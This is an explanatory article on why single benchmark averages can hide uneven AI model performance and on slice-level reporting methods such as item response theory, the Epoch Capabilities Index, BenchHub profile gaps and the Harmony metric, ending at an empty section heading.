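# Reporting AI benchmark results by task intent, domain and difficulty: broad gains and narrow ones

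## What an average score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, for testing and comparing AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, bugs in real software, or office work involving many documents. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and researchers use them to compare it with its predecessor and rivals.

Most readers see one number per benchmark, commonly the percentage of tasks the model got right. An aggregate score is any single number that summarises a whole benchmark or a set of them. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's summary of a longer publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes two things people may mean by such a score: how well the model does on the benchmark's own questions, and how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them. In both cases the score is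 an average over tasks that may have little in common. Slice-level reporting gives a separate result for each kind of task, so readers can tell whether a new model improved across the board or only in a few places.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, describes every evaluation as a table with a row for each model, a column for each task, and the model's result on the task in each cell. The table for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that an AI system must resolve, has 134 rows and 500 columns. An aggregate score is the mean of a row, so it shows how many tasks the model solved but not which ones. Two systems that each resolve 300 of the 500 issues both score 60%, though they may have as few as 100 solved issues in common.

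### Slices, cells and profiles

Reading 500 columns one at a time is tedious, so evaluators group the tasks into slices. A slice is a subset of a benchmark's tasks that share a stated property, most often intent, domain or difficulty.

Task intent is what the user wants from the model, such as fixing a bug, explaining a text or planning a project. Programming benchmarks alone cover several intents. Stanford AIMS Lab lists some that test completing a function and others that test editing existing code, predicting a program's output or repairing a reported fault. A benchmark's name doesn't always show which of these it tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a "coding ability" benchmark that tests only function completion, not debugging or code review.

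A task's domain is its subject matter, such as law, biology or programming. Intent and domain vary separately, since a user can ask for an explanation of a contract or of a sorting algorithm. A difficulty tier is a group of similarly hard tasks. Evaluators judge difficulty by how long the tasks take people, how experts rate them or how often models succeed. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in second-language teaching, bases its hard tier on model performance. The tier contains the 267 tasks on which the top three models all scored below 80%.

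A cell is a slice defined by two or more properties, such as hard bug-fixing tasks. A model's profile is its full set of scores across slices, and two models with nearly the same aggregate score can have different profiles. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, published an index that combines nine benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Opus 5.5 led 46% to 42% on real coding tasks, while Astra led 63% to 59% on scientific research tasks. A software firm might therefore reasonably choose Opus 5.5 and a laboratory might choose Astra.

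Some evaluators report a score for each ability but no overall score. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), which pools tests from many contributors, averages results within each ability but not across abilities, on the grounds that a composite of such different tests would be "neither meaningful nor informative".

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose that a benchmark's tasks fall into k slices that do not overlap and together cover everything. Write sᵢ for the model's score in slice i and wᵢ for that slice's weight. The aggregate score S is then

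S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where the weights add up to 1. If every task counts equally, each weight is simply the slice's share of the tasks, which is how Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, define it: the number of tasks in the slice divided by the number in the benchmark.

HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very hard questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, so each half has a weight of 0.5 in the aggregate. Artificial Analysis reports 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge for Claude Opus 5.5, which gives an aggregate of 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 58 = 68%. GPT-6 Astra also has 78% on reasoning but 50% on knowledge, which gives 64%. The aggregates show that Claude Opus 5.5 leads by 4 points, but not that the models tie on reasoning and differ by 8 points on knowledge.

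As long as the weights stay fixed, the change in S is the weighted sum of the changes in the slice scores. That is one equation with k unknowns, so the same rise in S can come from many different combinations of slice changes, including some in which slices got worse.

The weights in an average score usually depend on how many tasks of each kind somebody happened to collect. Stanford AIMS Lab observes that benchmark builders frequently use convenience samples of existing data without specifying what the domain should contain. The resulting mixes differ a good deal, even between benchmarks with similar aims. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used a trained classifier to sort the questions of many benchmarks by subject. Humanities and social science made up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, but more than half of those in MMLU, a widely used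 set of exam questions. People use both to summarise general ability. The Korean counterpart of MMLU was 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that scores lower on the Korean set than on the English one may be weaker in Korean or weaker in engineering, and the two aggregate scores alone are not enough to tell which.

An evaluator can also choose the weights deliberately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page for the October index, assigns 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, regardless of how many tasks each contains. CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, and HLE-Diamond each make up 10% of the index, but CritPt has 40 questions and HLE-Diamond has 1,000, so one CritPt question counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. If every task counted equally, one 3,000-question test of factual knowledge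 would make up 58% of the index and CritPt less than 1%.

Neither mix is uniquely right, and even deliberately chosen weights can be revised. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) had already dropped one science test, because the best models had nearly exhausted it, and shifted weight towards tests with private answers, which developers find harder to game. The October version changed the tests and weights again. The gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one whose developer lets outsiders download and run it) was 3 points under the previous version and 12 under the new one. Artificial Analysis based the 12-point figure on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out; the best models that outsiders could already download were 26 points behind the leader.

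### Two upgrades with the same average

A simple invented benchmark illustrates the problem. It has 400 programming tasks, split equally between bug fixing and code explanation, and half the tasks of each type are easy and half are hard. For both types, the current model solves 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Its developer is considering two possible upgrades.

| Cell | Tasks | Current model | Upgrade A | Upgrade B |
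|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug fixing | 100 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Hard bug fixing | 100 | 40 | 46 | 64 |
| Easy code explanation | 100 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Hard code explanation | 100 | 40 | 46 | 40 |
| **Average** | **400** | **60** | **66** | **66** |

Upgrade A is a uniform improvement, meaning that it adds the same number of percentage points, 6, in every slice. Upgrade B is a narrow gain because it adds 24 points to hard bug fixing and nothing anywhere else. A programmer who spends the day on hard bugs would much prefer B, but one who needs explanations of difficult code would get nothing from it. The average of 66 doesn't help either of them choose.

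Splitting scores by one property at a time only partly shows where a model improved. By difficulty, Upgrade B leaves easy tasks at 80 and raises hard tasks from 40 to 52, so a reader could easily conclude that the model got better at hard tasks in general. By intent, bug fixing rises from 60 to 72 while explanation stays at 60, so the model seems to have improved on bugs of every kind. Only the four cells that combine difficulty and intent show where the gain is. But each cell has only 100 tasks, compared with 200 in each single-property slice, so chance affects its score more.

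The upgrades also tie only because of the mix of tasks. Upgrade A adds 6 points to the average under any weights. Upgrade B adds 24 points times the weight of hard bug fixing, which comes to 6 because that weight is a quarter. If the builders had collected 160 hard bugs and 80 tasks of each other kind, the same upgrade B would have added 9.6 points and beaten A. With 40 hard bugs and 120 tasks of each other kind, it would have added 2.4 points and seemed minor.

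### Ability, difficulty and log-odds

Going from 80% to 86% and going from 40% to 46% are both gains of 6 points, but they may not be the same amount of progress. Comparing them requires some account of how success depends on the model and the task.

The standard account comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from who got which item right. Psychologists developed it for human exams. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies to language models a version that it credits to work by Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968, in which the chance P of a correct answer follows a logistic curve:

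P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both on one scale. P depends on the difference between them. It is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it climbs towards 1 along an S-shaped curve as ability rises past difficulty. The task's discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that a small increase in ability makes a big difference to the odds of success when a is high, while the chance of success changes gradually when a is low.

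If a task has a = 1 and a model's ability exceeds the task's difficulty by 1.39, then exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, and P = 1/1.25 = 0.80, the success rate in the easy cells above. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, here 0.80/0.20 = 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 1.39. On the logistic curve the log-odds always equal a(θ − b), so they rise in a straight line with ability, while percentages flatten out near 0 and 100. For a = 1, one extra unit of ability raises a model's success rate from 50% to 73% on a task at its own level, but only from 88% to 95% on a task two units below its ability.

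Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* proves that, under this curve, the number of correct answers contains all the information the results hold about ability, θ, if every task has the same discrimination. Knowing which tasks the model solved then adds nothing. If discrimination varies, a success on a sharply discriminating task should count for more than a success on a weakly discriminating one, but a plain count weights them equally. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted such curves to eight benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of them.

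Unequal discrimination is a fairly mild problem, since weighting the answers better can deal with it. Upgrade B is a harder problem. On these curves, a rise in θ raises the chance of success on every task, so changing θ alone cannot raise the hard bug fixing score by 24 points and leave the other three cells unchanged. Describing Upgrade B takes at least one number besides θ.

Researchers disagree about how often real models behave like Upgrade B and how much it matters when they do. Some hold that one score captures most of what there is to know about a model, because models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the rest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts whole benchmarks on a single logistic scale, but they grant that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*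 is among the works arguing that averages hide strengths and weaknesses that should guide the choice between models. The most sceptical view is that even a slice score is evidence of little beyond performance on its own tasks. This view draws on Stanford AIMS Lab's concern about inferring a general ability from particular test items.

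## The case for a single score

The case for a single score starts with the fact that models rank similarly on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks, two benchmarks at a time. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so changing the subject made little difference. If coding and mathematical ability varied independently, the correlation between categories would be close to zero.

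A model's coding score is a decent predictor of its mathematics score, so separate results for each subject add little.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI used this agreement to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability. Averaging raw scores wouldn't work, because few models have taken the same set of tests and 60% on an easy test means less than 60% on a hard one. The index therefore estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. It uses the logistic curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task:

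score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, the counterpart of a task's discrimination.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 50% on benchmark X, so A's capability equals X's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on X, which puts it 2 units above A. B scores 50% on benchmark Y, so Y is 2 units harder than X. Model C was tested only on Y and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above Y's difficulty. C is therefore 3 units above A, although they share no benchmark.

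Real scores never fit together so neatly. Ho and colleagues built the original version from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusted all these numbers to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so only differences between models are meaningful. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

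How much those differences change a test score depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI now fits it with a Bayesian method, introduced by Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end do little to separate models. The method also can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them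 to 0.1% and 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects to the influence of this adjustment. Changing a perfect score to 99.9% implies odds of 999 to 1, whereas changing it to 99% would imply odds of 99 to 1.

On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the previous high of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point gain equals about four months of progress at that pace. The Bayesian version also estimates the chance that one model is more capable than another, which is 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1.

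In the original version, a single number predicted scores rather well, which it would not do if abilities were unrelated. Ho and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

They also tried to predict time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds at a set rate. The index makes no assumption about task length, yet a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six of them had a higher R² than the index, but each of those six had data for at most 13 models. A composite should predict other results better than its parts do, and on this evidence the index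 mostly does.

### One large component and "Claudiness"

The index assumes a single dimension, so it can't show how many the data contain. Principal component analysis can help by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 post by Greg Burnham, applied it to the data behind the index. Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, using the best score where a model had several reasoning settings. Many models still lacked scores on many benchmarks, so Burnham estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, working in log-odds and giving more similar models more weight.

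The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The largest weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Moving up this component raises a model's score on every benchmark, which is why Burnham calls it general capability.

The second component was much smaller. It had positive weights on tests of agents that do office work or operate a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26). A colleague told Burnham, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". Burnham also compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. Claudiness was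 on the borderline between signal and noise, and the remaining components looked like noise.

Filling in the missing scores probably increased the share of variance that the first component explains. An estimate based on similar models leaves out what is peculiar to the model being estimated, so the completed table looks more orderly than a full set of real results would. The unexplained half of the variance is also hard to interpret. Some of it is surely random error, but a skill that only one benchmark tests would look much the same, because it wouldn't form a pattern across benchmarks either.

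Later evidence supports Claudiness more strongly than its borderline status suggested. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates an index for one subject by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimating each model's capability from that subject's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Using this measure, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Claude, including recent ones, though the mathematics deficit may be shrinking.

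### A deep world or a contingent one

Burnham suggests two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all.

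Separate improvements in each subject can produce benchmark data similar to those from a single underlying ability. For example, a developer's coding and mathematics teams might share nothing, so that work on one subject never helps the other. If each team adds 10 points a year, four successive yearly models could score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on both subjects. The two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated, just as they would be if a single ability had produced them.

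The history of AI offers examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Burnham considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though they might spend that way even if the training carried over well to other tasks.

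Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the question as open, but adds some evidence of transfer. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also rebuild software packages nearly as well in little-used programming languages as in popular ones. Neither result shows transfer to tasks very different from ordinary training material, since developers work on both puzzles and programming.

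A narrow upgrade like Upgrade B, which improved only hard bug fixing, couldn't happen in a deep world, but it happens in a contingent world whenever a developer pays to improve one skill and neglects the others.

### Noise, rankings and weights

A single score also varies less by chance, whether gains are broad or narrow, because it averages over many tasks rather than a few. Rankings can be even more stable, which may partly explain why benchmarks drove progress despite their faults. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", has studied that question.

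Suppose that half the answers in the key to a four-option test are replaced with random ones. A model that scored 80% drops to about 52.5%, and one that scored 60% drops to about 42.5%. Both scores are now far too low, but the better model still leads. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, checked this on ImageNet, an image-classification test. They randomly divided its 1,000 classes into 20 tasks, added a different amount of noise to each, and found that the ranking of 112 models barely changed.

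However, random pieces of one test tend to rank models in the same order. When tasks rank them differently, noise in one task can reverse the overall order. Suppose model A scores 80% and 40% on two four-option tests, and model B scores 60% and 65%. B leads on average, 62.5% to 60%. If half the answers in the second test's key are replaced with random ones, A's 40% falls to 32.5% and B's 65% falls to 45%, so A now leads 56.25% to 52.5%. The order within each test hasn't changed, but the noise has shrunk the gap on the second test, as giving that test a lower weight would.

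Zhang and Hardt looked for the mixture of noise that would change each benchmark's ranking of models most. They also measured each benchmark's diversity, from 0 if all tasks rank the models identically to 1 if the rankings are effectively random. GLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst noise reversed 11% of the pairs of models. OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, science and mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst noise reversed 54% of pairs. Across the benchmarks they tested, diversity and sensitivity to noise had a correlation of 0.96. The noise was extreme, sometimes leaving only about 1% of a task's answers intact, but it still reversed 13% of pairs on OpenLLM when at least half of every task's answers were left intact.

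Counting wins on each task instead of averaging scores creates a different problem, because adding a model can change the overall order of the existing models even if their order on each task stays the same. In more than half of the 11 win-based benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt examined, at least one leading model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

This weakens the case for a single score where it would be most useful, which is when models rank differently on different tasks. The overall ranking then depends heavily on the weight given to each task. The ranking is stable when models rank similarly across tasks, but reporting results by slice would add little in that case anyway.

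The Artificial Analysis index weights some benchmarks more heavily than others. A 10-point gain on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests models on making changes to open-source software, adds 1.5 points to the index. The same gain on GDP.pdf, which tests them on answering questions about long documents, adds 0.5. Better image understanding adds nothing, because Artificial Analysis tests it separately, along with speech and most languages other than English. Another 5% of the index rewards a low rate of false answers, so a model could gain there without any new knowledge, by declining questions it would have got wrong.

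Choices like these can decide which of two closely matched models ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point in October's index, and 0.4 of that point came from the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond. The two models tied on the reasoning questions, so using only those would have removed that part of the lead. The ECI, which uses different tests and takes its weights from its statistical fit, favours Astra. Neither margin is large, but two serious attempts to measure general ability rank these models in opposite order.

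The statistical fit also depends on human choices. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method.

### From many models to one upgrade

Scores on two subjects can correlate very strongly across models even when an upgrade improves only one of them. For the developer with separate coding and mathematics teams, each of the first four models scored the same on both subjects. The developer funds only the coding team for the fifth model, so the coding score rises 10 points to 90 while the mathematics score stays at 80. The correlation across all five models is still 0.97.

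The correlation is so high mostly because old and new models differ so much. Epoch AI warns that in its own figures, too, benchmarks with sparse results over many years will show higher correlations, since models years apart differ on almost any task. Its capability scores run from about 54 for a small 2023 model to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and most upgrades cover a tiny part of that range.

Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 155.9 on the general index, about 1 point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which scored 155.0. Epoch AI describes both models' mathematics scores as within 1 point of their general scores. A 1-point difference is small relative to the whole scale, but it is about as large as the gain between the two models, so mathematics could have improved twice as much as the general score or not at all.

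A general index would also be misleading for Upgrade B, because readers would expect the higher capability score to mean better explanations of code, which the upgrade doesn't deliver. Epoch AI acknowledges the opposite error, in which a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

If all anyone knows about a new model is that it gained several points on a broad index, the correlations justify guessing that it is somewhat better at most tasks, including untested ones. That guess is most reliable for a large jump between generations and least reliable for a small update from a developer with a known speciality. For a buyer who cares about one kind of work, a direct result on that work is useful even when the general score has gone up.

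## The case that averages hide what matters

An early example of a good average hiding a serious failure comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) describes a classifier that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Most of the positive images came from patients who already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The classifier did well on those patients and much worse on patients without a drain, whom a hospital most needs it to find. Hidden stratification occurs when one label covers several distinct groups of cases, nobody has marked the groups in the data, and the largest group dominates the score.

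Burnell and colleagues (2023) made the same complaint about AI as a whole in *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI*, a short article in *Science*. They asked researchers to break results down by features of the tasks and to publish the result on every test item, so that others could try their own breakdowns.

### Eureka and regressions between releases

*EUREKA*, a 2024 Microsoft Research report by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, splits the results of 12 of the leading models of the time by kind of input and by test condition. It uses benchmarks on which roughly half the models or more scored below 80%. No model was best overall. Even within one test of geometric reasoning about images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at ordering objects by depth and Gemini 1.5 Pro at ordering them by height.

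Their clearest case of a misleading average comes from ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 groups of people that a model has to classify as toxic or neutral. These are the accuracies of four of the models, in percent:

| Model | All statements | Neutral | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 Preview | 84.1 | 90.9 | 74.6 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 84.1 | 80.6 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.4 | 92.1 | 81.1 |
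| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.0 | 94.1 | 74.8 |

The first two models have the same average, but GPT-4 failed on a quarter of the toxic statements and Mistral on a ninth. The last two rows are successive releases of Llama. Its average fell by only 1.4 points, but its accuracy on toxic statements fell by 6.3 points while its accuracy on neutral ones rose by 2.

Balachandran and colleagues systematically compared newer and older models in the Claude, GPT and Llama families to find such regressions, meaning items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The regression rate varied by task and measure, but it exceeded 10% in several cases across the three families, and in some subcategories regressions outweighed improvements. If an update fixes 15% of the items and breaks 10%, the developer reports a gain of 5 points, and the average doesn't show that anything broke. A company whose product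 relied on the broken items would then learn of the failures from its customers.

Some of these regressions probably don't reflect real changes in the model. When Balachandran and colleagues ran identical prompts three times with the randomness setting at zero, GPT-4 Turbo gave inconsistent results on 19% of the geometry items, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 26% of a set of image questions. With that much variation, comparing two runs of the same model would show apparent regressions. But the two Llama models' results were almost perfectly repeatable, so run-to-run variation can't explain their regressions.

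### BenchHub and the profile gap

Eureka's slices were specific to each benchmark. Comparing models across benchmarks requires labeling all the questions the same way. BenchHub, the system behind *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, is an attempt to do that. It pools 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in 10 languages, mainly English and Korean.

BenchHub uses six labels. Three apply to a whole dataset: the kind of task, the answer format, and whether the model needs outside tools such as a web browser. The other three apply to each question:

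- subject, with six broad categories and 64 narrower ones
- skill, which is knowledge, reasoning, or values and alignment
- cultural specificity, meaning whether the question depends on a particular culture or region

A small language model labels each question. On validation sets, it got 87% of subject labels, 97% of skill labels and 99% of cultural labels right. Task type, the closest of the six to intent, gets one label per dataset, so BenchHub is a better guide to differences between subjects than between intents.

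One early result was that benchmark names describe their contents poorly. Among the English questions, 65% fell outside the subjects the benchmark's creators had advertised. The labeller gets about one subject in eight wrong, so labelling errors must explain some of this mismatch, but far from all of it.

The more important result for slice-level reporting uses a measure called the profile gap, which is the average absolute difference in accuracy between two models across a set of categories. The two upgrades in the invented programming benchmark both averaged 66%, so their overall gap was 0. They differed by 6 points in three of the four cells and by 18 in hard bug fixing, so their profile gap was (6 + 18 + 6 + 6)/4 = 9 points. The profile gap is larger because a lead in one category doesn't cancel a deficit in another, as it does in the overall average.

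*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports results for 15 open-weights models on about 33,000 English questions. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.2 points. The median profile gap was 4.7 points by subject, 5.0 by skill and 4.5 by cultural specificity, and the largest profile gap was 8.5 points, by subject. The profile gap ignores the signs of the differences, so random error can only inflate it on average. This would be a serious problem for narrow categories with 150 questions each, but it is much less serious for skill, which divides the 33,000 questions into just three groups.

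Models with similar averages typically differ by around 5 points in a given category, about four times the gap between their averages. That difference is too small to make a bad model good, but it is enough to change the rankings. Of all pairs of models, 29.5% swapped places between science and the art and sports category. A model's best and worst ranks among the 15 were typically five places apart across subjects and three apart across skills.

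The models' ranking also depended on how many questions the test included from each subject. The researchers repeatedly drew 1,000-question tests using four mixes of subjects, and a model's average accuracy moved by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. About half of the comparisons between mixes showed a statistically significant change in a model's rank. However, with 100 draws per mix, even a fairly small change can be statistically significant, and the overall ranking stayed broadly the same.

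The last experiment simulates choosing a model for a specific job. For each of five imagined applications, the researchers selected the relevant questions and compared the top five models on them with the top five on a general test balanced by subject. The two sets of models differed for all five applications. For an English legal chatbot, the researchers kept law questions that required reasoning and a free-form answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B came first on those, ahead of the larger Qwen3-Next-80B, which had led the general test. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two models stayed the same, but Mistral Small moved into third place and Qwen3-30B-A3B dropped out of the top five. Nobody deployed the models, so the experiment doesn't show that the tailored choice would work better in practice, but a buyer who read only the general ranking would have started from a different shortlist.

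Similar cases turn up wherever evaluators publish the components of an average. BabyLM is a yearly contest in training language models on very little text, at most 10 million words in its smallest track. Its overall score averages nine measures, seven of language ability and two of how closely the model's behaviour resembles that of human readers and learners. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists two entries that were practically tied in the September standings, with overall scores of 40.86 and 40.93. The first averaged 53.6 on language ability and −3.7 on resemblance to humans, and the second 51.8 and 2.9. The first had the best language score of the ten entries compared in the paper but ranked eighth among them overall.

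### How Harmony works

A profile takes longer to read than a single number and is awkward to compare across dozens of benchmarks. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore propose publishing a second number, Harmony, next to the average to warn readers when the average may be misleading. Harmony runs from 0 to 1, and a high value is supposed to mean that the average fairly summarizes the model's performance across the different parts of the benchmark.

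The first step is to divide the benchmark into slices, and Harmony does this without human categories. It relies on what the paper calls predictive similarity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For each question, the method feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and averages the probabilities that the model gives at each position. Two questions are similar if these averaged distributions are close:

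similarity = exp(−τ × ½[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)])

p and q are the two distributions, and τ is a scaling constant. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is 0 when the two are identical, which gives a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they differ more. A clustering algorithm then groups similar questions, trying every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keeping the number that gives the cleanest separation.

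Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether predictive similarity groups questions by anything like subject. They built a set of questions, each with two paraphrases and two decoys that shared its wording but had different answers. Predictive similarity matched questions with their paraphrases 78% of the time and with decoys 2% of the time. For the best method that compares texts by their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), the figures were 54% and 21%. On high-school questions from MMLU, the groups' agreement with the official subjects scored 55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, so the groups are related to the official subjects but don't reproduce them.

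The second step measures how close each slice's score is to the average. With sᵢ for the score in slice i, wᵢ for its share of the questions and S for the average, as before, each slice gets a proximity

Kᵢ = exp(−((sᵢ − S)/b)²)

This is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve that equals 1 for a slice at the average and is close to 0 for a slice far from it. The bandwidth b determines what counts as far. It is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of the slice scores (the typical distance of a slice's score from the median score), but never less than 2 percentage points.

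The third step multiplies each proximity by the slice's size and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

Finally, Harmony is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Entropy is highest when the shares are all equal and falls to 0 when one slice's share is 1. For example, three slices of equal size with scores of 50%, 70% and 90% have an average of 70%, a median absolute deviation of 20 points and a b of 29.7 points. Their proximities are 0.63, 1 and 0.63, their shares are 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28, and Harmony is 0.98.

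### What Harmony found

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models from five open-weights families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Harmony tended to vary less between models on benchmarks where its average was high (the correlation between mean and variance was −0.79), so some benchmarks seem to be consistently more even than others.

To test whether this affected scores, the researchers removed questions that were very similar to others, which shrinks the overrepresented slices. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. On benchmarks with low Harmony, such as the biomedical questions of PubMedQA, it often changed by a statistically significant amount. The original procedure removed more questions where Harmony was low, up to half of them, which would itself produce bigger changes. But the pattern held when the researchers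 removed the same fraction from every benchmark, at five fractions. This is the best evidence for Harmony, because it links a low value to an average that depends on which questions the builders happened to include.

Harmony fell as models got larger in the Qwen and Llama families and rose in Gemma and OLMo, so size alone doesn't predict how evenly a model performs. In two OLMo models, Harmony dipped early in training and then rose steadily while overall accuracy hardly changed, so someone watching only the average would have concluded that little was happening.

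The paper also breaks individual benchmarks into slices. In college physics, Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-4B by 69.6% to 58.8%, but the smaller model led in special relativity, 71% to 57%, and in electromagnetism, 83% to 67%. The average hides these reversals, but they are weak evidence about the models' ability in either topic. Judging by the percentages, the special relativity slice has 14 questions and the electromagnetism slice has six, so the smaller model led by only two questions and one question, respectively.

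A benchmark with an uneven mix of topics can still have an average that isn't misleading, but checking this requires the scores for each topic. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, general scientific principles and biology make up 57% of the questions and chemistry less than 5%, so a model could do very badly at chemistry and still score well overall. The largest Gemma 3 model scored between 84% and 89% in all seven topics. Its average was 87.5%, and would be 87.3% if every topic had equal weight.

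### Where Harmony fails

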